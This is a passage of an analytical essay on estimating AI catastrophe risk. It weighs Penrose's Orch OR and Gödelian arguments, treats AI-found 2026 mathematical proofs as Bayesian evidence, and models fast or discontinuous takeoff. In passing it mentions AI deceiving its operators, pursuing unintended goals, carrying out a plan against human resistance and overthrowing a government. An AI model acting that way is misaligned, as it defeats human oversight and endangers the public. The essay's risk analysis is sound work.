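Orch OR gives its believers little reason to worry about existing quantum computers, even though these machines run on superpositions. On Penrose's account, a superposition has to last until gravity collapses it, which happens quickly only when a great deal of mass is involved. If 20 billion tubulins collapse in 25 milliseconds, a single tubulin would take about 16 years. The superpositions in today's quantum computers generally shift much less mass than a single tubulin would, and their surroundings or their operators end them long before gravity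 could. The moral question would still arise for other hardware. A machine designed to hold large masses in superposition until gravity collapsed them would be a serious candidate for consciousness, and a computer made of living neurons might be one too, because neurons contain microtubules.

Orch OR's account of experience, even if correct, would not by itself make capable AI less dangerous. A system that feels nothing can still write malicious code, deceive its operators or pursue a goal its designers did not intend. An analyst who became certain that chips cannot be conscious would have no reason to change a 10% estimate of catastrophe on that basis alone. Penrose's theory is relevant to that estimate only because it also claims that human understanding involves something no computer can do.

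## Non-computable cognition and the limits of machines

Penrose's case for the limits of computers starts from the first incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it cannot prove both a statement and its negation. According to Gödel's theorem, for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

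Gödel constructed such a statement by coding facts about proofs as facts about numbers. It amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system is consistent, no such proof exists, so the statement is true. Gödel's second theorem shows that the system, if consistent, also cannot prove its own consistency.

These limits apply to computers because a program can list everything that follows from a formal system, and a formal system can describe whatever a program produces. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) makes the question about minds precise by asking whether some program could have exactly the same mathematical output as an ideal human mind that makes no mistakes and never runs out of time or memory.

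### The argument and its weak step

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no program could, and Penrose revived the argument in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. It has five steps:

1. Suppose a program, F, produces exactly the mathematical truths that human mathematicians can in principle establish.
2. Mathematicians can see that F is sound, meaning that it produces only truths, so they can see that it is consistent.
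3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove that it is consistent.
4. Mathematicians can therefore establish a truth that F cannot produce, which contradicts step 1.
5. So no such program exists.

Most critics attack step 2. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the basic objection in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument. Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then the unprovable statement is true. F can prove that conditional too. To show that the statement itself is true, which F cannot do, a mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody has explained how anyone could know this about a program complicated enough to do all of human mathematics.

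Koellner's example adds the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, to ordinary arithmetic as an extra axiom. The resulting system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was. A proof found with AI has since settled that case, but it was only an illustration. Someone who could tell whether any given formal system is consistent would already have an ability that no computer has. The argument can't start by assuming that mathematicians have this ability, because that would assume its conclusion.

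### What Gödel's theorems do imply

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical truths it can never prove, or both. He believed the first but did not think he could prove it. Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, points out that people who think the mind is a computer can accept the second, that some problems are absolutely unsolvable.

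The logician William Reinhardt later proved Gödel's either-or conclusion from explicit axioms about an ideal mind. Under these generous axioms, the mind knows every truth of pure logic, including those too long for anyone to write down, and everything that follows from what it knows. It never believes anything false, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Reinhardt and the logician Timothy Carlson then worked out which views about minds and machines are compatible with these axioms.

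| View | Compatible with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some program has the same mathematical output as the ideal mind | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The ideal mind knows that some program has the same output | Yes (Carlson) |
| The ideal mind knows of one particular program that it has the same output | No (Reinhardt) |

An ideal mind could know that it is equivalent to some program without being able to identify which one, just as people can know that one ticket in a lottery will win without knowing which. Koellner thinks Lucas and Penrose may have overlooked this distinction, and concludes that nobody can derive their result from these axioms alone. Lucas and Penrose would need further assumptions, and it is hard to see which ones they have in mind.

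### Penrose's replies

Penrose tried to avoid the objection in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* with a new argument that does not require anyone to know which program they are. A mathematician considers a program F and supposes that it captures every method of proof available to humans. Those methods are sound, so F would be sound. So would F′, the system made by adding the statement "I am F" to F. The Gödel statement for F′ would then be true, although F′ could not prove it. But the mathematician has just derived that statement from the assumption "I am F", and F′ was supposed to include such reasoning. Penrose concludes that the mathematician cannot be F, whatever F is.

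Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds this argument more interesting than the older one but attributes the contradiction to a different assumption. The mathematician assumes that human reasoning is sound and that humans can know this. That leads to a contradiction even for a mind that is not a computer, so the mistake may be assuming that humans can know their reasoning is sound, rather than supposing that the mathematician is F.

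Penrose (1996) replied that the contradiction disappears if the argument covers only claims that a particular computation will never stop. He imagined a being that believes every true claim of this kind and nothing else. Such a being could trust itself without contradiction, because the paradoxical claim in Chalmers's objection is of a different kind.

This shows that self-trust can be consistent, but not that the new argument works. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that the argument requires a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth, the kind of notion that gives rise to paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. A modified theory allows a valid argument along Penrose's lines, but only by relying on a pathological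 feature that makes the argument implausible.

Some critics pointed out that human mathematicians make errors, so they may not be sound. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that anyone who thinks mathematical reasoning is unsound at root is undermining the sciences that depend on it. But critics can make the weaker claim that mathematicians lack the certainty step 2 requires, which could be true even if they are right nearly all the time and have good evidence of it. A program could also find and correct its own mistakes.

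Penrose also accepted that people might be running a program they could never recognize as sound, but he thought this far-fetched. Such a program would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, an ability that would have been no use to our distant ancestors. He thought that natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability is non-computable. His argument has some force against a program that evolved specifically for advanced mathematics, but natural selection could equally have favoured a general, computable ability to reason, with mathematics as a by-product.

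Penrose argued that even if nobody could read the program inside an intelligent robot, its makers would know the procedure that produced it, and logicians could use that procedure to construct the matching formal system. Today's AI systems fit this description in one respect, since their developers know the training methods but, as Nesterov (2026) observes in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, nobody can understand the resulting algorithms. However, Penrose's argument works only for a system that people can see to be sound, and knowing how a system was trained does not show that everything it produces is true.

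Penrose complained that his critics presumed his argument had a flaw, and that hardly any of them took seriously the possibility that he was right. That complaint does not apply to Reinhardt's and Carlson's proofs, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of Penrose. The proofs remove the main reason for thinking the mind is not a computer, though they do not show that it is one. Without support from Gödel, the idea of a non-computable mind deserves low credence, because a non-computable brain would need new physics. Penrose acknowledges that nobody has yet discovered the physical theory he has in mind.

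### Three claims about computers and minds

People use "non-computable cognition" for at least three different claims, which have very different consequences for risk.

| Claim | Effect on the estimated risk from capable AI |
|---|---|
| The mind does something non-computable | None by itself |
| No computer can simulate a brain | Small: it rules out making AI by copying a brain into software, which is not how the leading systems work |
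| No computer can match human results | Large: AI would fall short of the best human work |

If no computer can match human results, then no computer can fully simulate a brain, since a full simulation would produce the same results. But computers could match human results even if they can't fully simulate a brain. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters without simulating their brains. A non-computable step in the brain might also make so little difference to behaviour that an approximate simulation would be good enough for most purposes.

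*Between The Motion And The Act* (Maudlin, 1995) separates how human understanding arises from what behaviour a computer can produce. Everything a person says and does in a lifetime is finite, so some program could in principle produce the same behaviour, even if the person's mind is not computable. Penrose objected that a program with a stored answer for every possible conversation would have to be exponentially larger than the person it imitated, and that whoever compiled its answers to mathematical questions would need to understand mathematics. He is right that nobody could build such a machine, but it still follows logically from Maudlin's argument that a non-computable mind does not guarantee behaviour that no computer can produce.

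Penrose believed all three claims and made bold predictions about behaviour. He did not think a computer-controlled robot could keep up a conversation that flowed easily and sounded intelligent. He also expected that perceptive questioning would, in most cases, eventually expose any computer that lacked genuine understanding. Chatbots now converse fluently with hundreds of millions of people, and this fluency was evidence against his view of what computers can do even before any of them proved an important theorem.

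### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is an especially good test of whether computers can match human results. Penrose's argument is about mathematics, so if people have a non-computable advantage anywhere, they should have it there.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. The conjecture proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be one unit apart. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory, which seems remote from the question, to show that more pairs are possible. In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the number theorist Arul Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". François Charton, an AI engineer, says in the same article that building new mathematical theories is still "completely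 out of reach".

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code proves it, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

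On 2 December Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem found by an internal Claude model. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. It asks whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space, maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The model constructed an operator that does not. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean version of the solution and ran it through three separate checkers, which all accepted it.

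These three results are part of a larger change. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counted solutions to famous open problems using a list on Wikipedia. People solved about three a year from 2015 to 2025, all without AI. The count for 2026 is 13, all with AI, including a proposed theory of quantum gravity.

The computers deserve more credit in some cases than in others. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites reporting that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. A follower of Penrose could say that Alpöge supplied the insight and Claude did the labour. That is harder to say about the single-prompt results, or about a problem that the amateur Liam Price solved in the spring of 2026. According to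 Physics World, Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. The model found a proof less than a page long, using an approach they had not tried.

### How far the proofs should move a credence

A rough estimate needs two probabilities, both as they would have looked at the start of 2026. The first is the chance that AI would produce results like these within the year if computers can match human results. That chance was well below 100%, even for people who expected machines to do great mathematics eventually. As late as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, recalls betting in September 2025 that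 AI would settle it before a human did, but he stressed how uncertain he was. Suppose the chance was 20%.

The other probability is the chance of the same results if no computer can match what human mathematicians do. It should be very small, though human guidance keeps it above zero. If it is 0.2%, the Bayes factor is 1/100. Applying that factor once for each of the three problems would be wrong, because similar AI methods produced all three solutions.

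Suppose the analyst with a 2% credence in non-computable cognition assigned half of that to versions in which computers cannot match human results.

| Possibility | Credence before | Chance of the 2026 results | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mind is non-computable, and computers cannot match its results | 1% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| The mind is non-computable, but computers can match its results | 1% | 20% | 1.01% |
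| The mind is computable | 98% | 20% | 98.98% |

After the proofs, the analyst's credence in non-computable cognition falls by half, from 2% to about 1%. The credence that computers cannot match human results falls much further, to 0.01%, and only that claim lowers the risk much. If the risk is 10% at baseline and 2% if computers cannot match human results, the overall estimate rises from 9.92% before the proofs to 9.999% after them. The earlier figure of 9.84% was lower because the analyst had counted the whole 2% credence as a reason to expect weaker AI.

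Someone who thinks human guidance mattered more might put the chance of the results at 2% instead of 0.2%. The credence that computers cannot match human results then falls to 0.1%, and the overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 9.99%, so the disagreement hardly affects it.

These proofs do not show that computers can match people at everything. A sceptic might accept them and still doubt that AI can manage a company or win a war. But Gödel's theorem does not support that doubt, which needs separate evidence. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

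Sceptics can also move to a harder test. Häggström describes a researcher who said, less than a week after the proof appeared, that AI cannot be creative because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Posing good questions is a real skill, and so is building theories, which Charton mentions. But if sceptics narrow their claim each time AI succeeds, it rules out less and less. An analyst who wants to use the claim in a risk estimate should write down in advance what AI will be unable to do.

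### Why the claim about the mind survives

The 2026 proofs do not refute the claim that the mind does something non-computable, because a computer can in principle find any theorem that has a formal proof. Nesterov uses the mathematician David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program could write out every possible sequence of symbols, shortest first, and check each one against the rules, so it would eventually reach any proof that exists. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem, which concerns truths that have no proof in a given formal system.

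Blind search would be hopeless in practice. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ sequences of 100 symbols, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Claude must have had good ways of choosing what to try. This is strong evidence that computers can do well at the part of mathematics that feels like insight, but it doesn't show whether human brains do it the same way.

A defender of Penrose can also point out that people chose the axioms. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) found that the main theorems in Alpöge's code depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Penrose holds that mathematicians go beyond computation when they see that a set of axioms is trustworthy and so accept its Gödel statement. Claude did not need to take that step to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so its success does not test whether a computer could.

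This defence is reasonable, but the claim it preserves has almost no bearing on risk. That claim could hold even if a computer surpassed every living mathematician at proving theorems, as long as an ideal mathematician with unlimited time could reach some truth that the computer could not. Being unable to prove its own consistency would not make a program that wrote malicious code or designed a weapon any less dangerous.

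### Proofs without understanding

Another reply accepts that the AI proofs are correct but denies that correctness matters most. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has traditionally been something mathematicians could grasp, check for themselves and share. It gave them both certainty that a theorem was true and the ideas that made it true. Formal proofs give only the certainty, and De Toffoli and Duede think that having so many of them may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

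The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good example for proponents of non-computable cognition. Pagel writes that no human has read its 17 million lines. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein began a readable guide with the help of AI models, but the 265-page second draft reduces the hypothesis to 13 others that it does not prove. By contrast, the mathematician Jared Lichtman called the short proof that Price obtained a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant arguments.

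De Toffoli and Duede are mainly concerned with what human readers learn. Whether the AI itself understands anything is a separate question, and people who disagree about it can still agree about what AI can do. Penrose linked understanding to capability by predicting that a machine's lack of understanding would eventually show in its behavior. His followers could drop that prediction, but they would then have no reason to think a lack of understanding makes AI safer.

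Most of the harms that worry analysts do not require an AI system to understand what it is doing. A program that finds a flaw in a bank's software can do the same damage with or without understanding. A lack of understanding would matter if it made AI systems fail in unfamiliar situations. Such failures might stop a system from carrying out a long plan against human resistance, but they might also cause accidents, so the effect on total risk is unclear.

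The unreadable proofs are a bad sign for safety in one respect. Mathematicians can trust a proof they do not understand because Lean checks every step against fixed rules, but no comparable checker exists for a business strategy or a plan to reorganize a power grid. If AI systems produce plans as hard to follow as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people will have to either reject them or accept them without knowing whether they are safe.

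### One premise behind two theories

Non-computable cognition and Orch OR share a premise and an author, Roger Penrose. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains, Penrose infers from the Gödel argument that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. He also thinks there are strong reasons unrelated to Gödel for his physical and biological proposals, so Orch OR would lose only some of its support without the Gödel argument.

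The full version of Orch OR includes non-computable cognition, so the two theories are not independent. In an earlier example, non-computable cognition had a credence of 2%, of which 0.5 percentage points were for Orch OR. The chance that both are true is therefore 0.5%. An analyst who treated them as independent would multiply 0.5% by 2% and get 0.01%, one-fiftieth of the correct figure.

Evidence about one theory should therefore change the credence in the other. Suppose half of the 0.5% credence in Orch OR was for versions in which computers cannot match human results. The mathematics of 2026 would then lower the credence in Orch OR to about 0.26%, although none of it involved an experiment on a brain. A laboratory result five times more probable if Orch OR is true than if it is false would raise the original credences, from 0.5% to about 2.5% for Orch OR and from 2% to about 3.9% for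 non-computable cognition.

The link is weaker for someone who believes only that ordinary chips cannot be conscious. A computer that feels nothing could still prove the Riemann hypothesis, so such proofs are no reason to abandon that belief. An analyst should also avoid counting Penrose's reputation twice. His standing as a physicist is a reason to examine both theories, but his support for both is one person's judgement, and a mistake in the Gödel argument would affect both.

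## Discontinuous takeoff

The prediction of a discontinuous takeoff would raise estimates of AI risk if it were true, whereas Penrose's theories would lower them. Because it is a forecast, events may also settle it within a few years. Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or longer. These labels describe only how long a takeoff lasts, so a short one can still be smooth.

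### Fast, accelerating and discontinuous progress

Suppose AI systems have been gaining 10 points a year on some scale of ability. If they had always gained 30 a year, progress would be fast but steady. If the yearly gains grow from 10 to 14 to 20, progress is accelerating. If the gains stay at 10 a year until a single new system adds 100 points, progress is discontinuous. The research group AI Impacts measures such a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, so this would be a ten-year jump.

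The group looked for jumps in 37 technological trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate on some measure. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts 2015) counts another 53 jumps that were smaller or less certain. The sizes below come from AI Impacts' *The Biggest Technological Leaps* and from the survey's results by technology (AI Impacts 2015).

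| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 6,000 |
| Argon flashes | Brightness of artificial light | About 1,000 |
| R-7 ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| Lockheed Constellation airliner, 1945 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 25 |

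Large jumps happen, but they are rare even in a collection assembled by people looking for them. Whether progress jumps also depends on how it is measured. Aeroplanes had been improving for years before 1919, but the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped that year, when one could first fly the whole way. AI could likewise improve smoothly on tests and still jump in what it can do, for example when it becomes reliable enough to run a research project without help.

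A century of progress in one jump is a very demanding standard for AI, a field about 70 years old. A system that delivered five years of progress overnight would fall far short of it but would still leave governments and safety researchers almost no time to prepare. An analyst who assigns a probability to discontinuous takeoff should therefore say how large a jump counts as discontinuous.

### The argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano

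From 2008 onwards, Yudkowsky developed I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson and in later essays. He compares the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. If each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly less than one other to split, the reaction dies out, and if it causes slightly more than one, the reaction grows until something stops it. He argues that a small improvement in an AI system's ability to improve itself could have a similarly large effect. He also points out that only humans have built rockets, even though human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have much the same design.

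AI Impacts lists further reasons why some people expect a jump. A single insight can greatly improve software, developers can use a new algorithm without building factories, and intelligent behaviour may have a few simple ingredients.

Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a continuous path in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an AI system that is excellent at AI research, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That system would still be valuable, so competing companies would use it, and the world would change a good deal before the excellent one arrived. Christiano thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading because evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology. AI companies are trying to build capable systems, so they are less likely to miss a large and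 easy improvement.

Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output. He expects output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, output takes more than 20 years to double, so even the path he called slow would be faster than anything in economic history.

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's outlook by a Bayes factor of about 2. But another system had reached silver-medal level a year earlier, so the result suggests faster progress than Christiano expected rather than a sudden jump.

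Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year. People still disagree about whether takeoff will be continuous, but the disagreement matters less for planning when even a continuous path might be that short.

### The feedback loop in numbers

Economists' models of research can make Good's argument precise. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work a company gets from a fixed number of chips, and let I be all the research effort that has gone into improving it. A simple model says:

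S = Iʳ

The exponent r is the return to research. It gives the number of times software quality doubles whenever total research effort doubles.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research, so that software twice as good does research twice as fast. Each doubling of quality requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is therefore:

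2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1, the extra research and the extra speed cancel out, and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1.

With an r of 1.25, each doubling needs 1.74 times as much research as the last but takes only 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.2 months and the third about 4.5. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

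6 + 6 × 0.87 + 6 × 0.87² + … = 6 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months

In theory, software quality becomes infinite in under four years. The first ten doublings, which together improve it about a thousandfold, take 35 months, and the next ten take less than nine.

| Return to research, r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to unlimited growth on paper, if the first doubling takes six months |
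|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | Never, because progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | 1 | Never, because software doubles every six months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 3.9 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

Progress in this model accelerates without any sudden jump. People tracking the software would see doubling times shrink by 13% at each step, which would give them some warning. However, the second ten doublings would have taken five years at the original pace, so someone who checked only once a year might well describe the result as a discontinuity. The total time also depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. If automated researchers achieved it in one month instead of six, the whole process would take less than eight months.

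### What could slow the loop

No real technology improves without limit, so r must eventually fall. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that it might fall early. The hypothesis predicts growth far outside ordinary experience, and in his view its supporters have not produced the strong evidence this requires. Good ideas also tend to become harder to find. It now takes about 18 times as many researchers to double the density of computer chips every two years as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that ability may rise much more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while chess programs' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line.

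The history of chips is less damaging to the feedback model than it first appears. Research effort doubled about four times while chip density doubled about twenty times, so r was around 5. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find while r stays well above 1. The feedback loop requires only that software improve faster than the difficulty of improving it grows. Thorstad's point about ability is harder to answer, because doubling the efficiency of software might make a system only slightly better at choosing which experiments to run.

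The other main obstacle is computing power. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips, and better software does not immediately produce more chips. Suppose progress depends equally on labour and computing power, so doubling labour alone raises research output by only 41%. With an r of 1.25, each doubling of software quality would then take 1.23 times as long as the last, so progress would slow and the explosion would end.

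In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published estimates by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. They estimated that once AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These figures are unusually helpful here because they use nearly the same unit as AI Impacts. Their weakness is that the range for r is wide enough to include both a loop that quickly dies out and one that explodes.

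In November 2026 Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, revised his views after METR had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. He divides the loop into three stages:

1. More capable AI provides more research labour. He now thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to.
2. More labour produces more research progress overall, even with a fixed supply of chips. He raised his estimate only slightly. The rate of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of the bottleneck. It does not rule out a limit at several times today's pace.
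3. More research makes AI more capable. He thinks this effect is a bit stronger than he had believed.

Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but that it "could still go either way".

Some algorithms may help substantially only in very large training runs, which could also slow a takeoff. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If so, past algorithmic progress depended partly on the growing supply of chips, and researchers with a fixed supply would make less progress. Davidson guesses that the effect is small because companies probably compare their algorithms with recent ones, at similar scales. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle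 the question.

### Who believes it

The median respondent to the large survey of AI researchers described earlier gave the basic argument for an intelligence explosion roughly even odds of being correct. The 2016 edition asked about something closer to a jump: how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of matching them. The median answer was 10%, and the middle half of answers ran from 1% to 25%. So researchers took the feedback loop seriously, but most doubted it would work that quickly.

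These answers predate modern chatbots, and later panels mostly ask when AI will reach a given level. AI could reach that level on the same date through a sudden jump or a steady climb, so these later forecasts don't show which one the panelists expect.

A short takeoff is no longer a fringe view among people who study the question full time. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a podcast discussion about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a well-known sceptic whose median date for full automation is 2040, put it at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence. Patel, the podcast's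 host, had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but now expects it by 2030 for reasons he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

Most of these people chose the subject because they already thought it important, so their views do not represent the field. They also forecast a rapid feedback loop, which need not involve a discontinuity. What remains a minority view is that a large part of the increase in capability will happen in one step, before anyone has had much experience with slightly less capable systems.

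### Tasks that take people hours

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then found the task length at which an AI system has a 50% success rate. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

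METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Progress has since sped up, and one year at the new pace brings nearly as much as two years at the old one. But the speed-up is not recent. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, reported that horizons were already growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth has not slowed yet, but it has not visibly accelerated over the past year either, and there has been no jump.

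The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model moving through the 2-to-30-minute range could appear to improve suddenly. The leading systems had passed that range by 2026, so it cannot explain their recent gains.

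ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time matters more than the horizons for judging whether progress has jumped.

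Results on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecast length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. Real work has unclear goals and no automatic scoring, so a feedback loop that depends on AI doing such work may start later than the test results imply. A jump would still be possible, because the gap could close quickly once AI systems learn to handle messy tasks.

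### Faster research at Anthropic

A feedback loop should show up first inside the companies that build AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes what METR staff found when they spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

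Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless changed its forecasts substantially. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI assistance alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in the most aggressive version of their model. They now put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, depending on the forecaster.

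Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75%. The speed-up from AI assistance, however, was about five months ahead of the scenario. Since progress was slower than forecast on one measure and faster on another within a year, there could well be further surprises.

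*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, offers a simpler explanation for the change at Anthropic. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by about as much in late 2025. AI systems were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first change, so the second may be the same improvement in training reaching Anthropic later. If so, it is a one-time gain and not a sign of a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this explanation some support, finding that progress on three of four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The speedup was mainly in programming and mathematics, where models can get plenty of practice because a computer can check their answers. METR's report allows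 for part of this explanation, since METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

The Anthropic data also contain the best candidate for a jump in capability. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos, the first of a new and larger family of models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. The company's unreleased models rule out that reading, because they continue along a steeper line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well.

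Any jump was small by AI Impacts' standard. If progress ran at double speed for the year up to October 2026, the company gained one extra year of progress. If all of that extra progress had arrived with Mythos, the jump would have been about a year.

### The fall in pretraining loss

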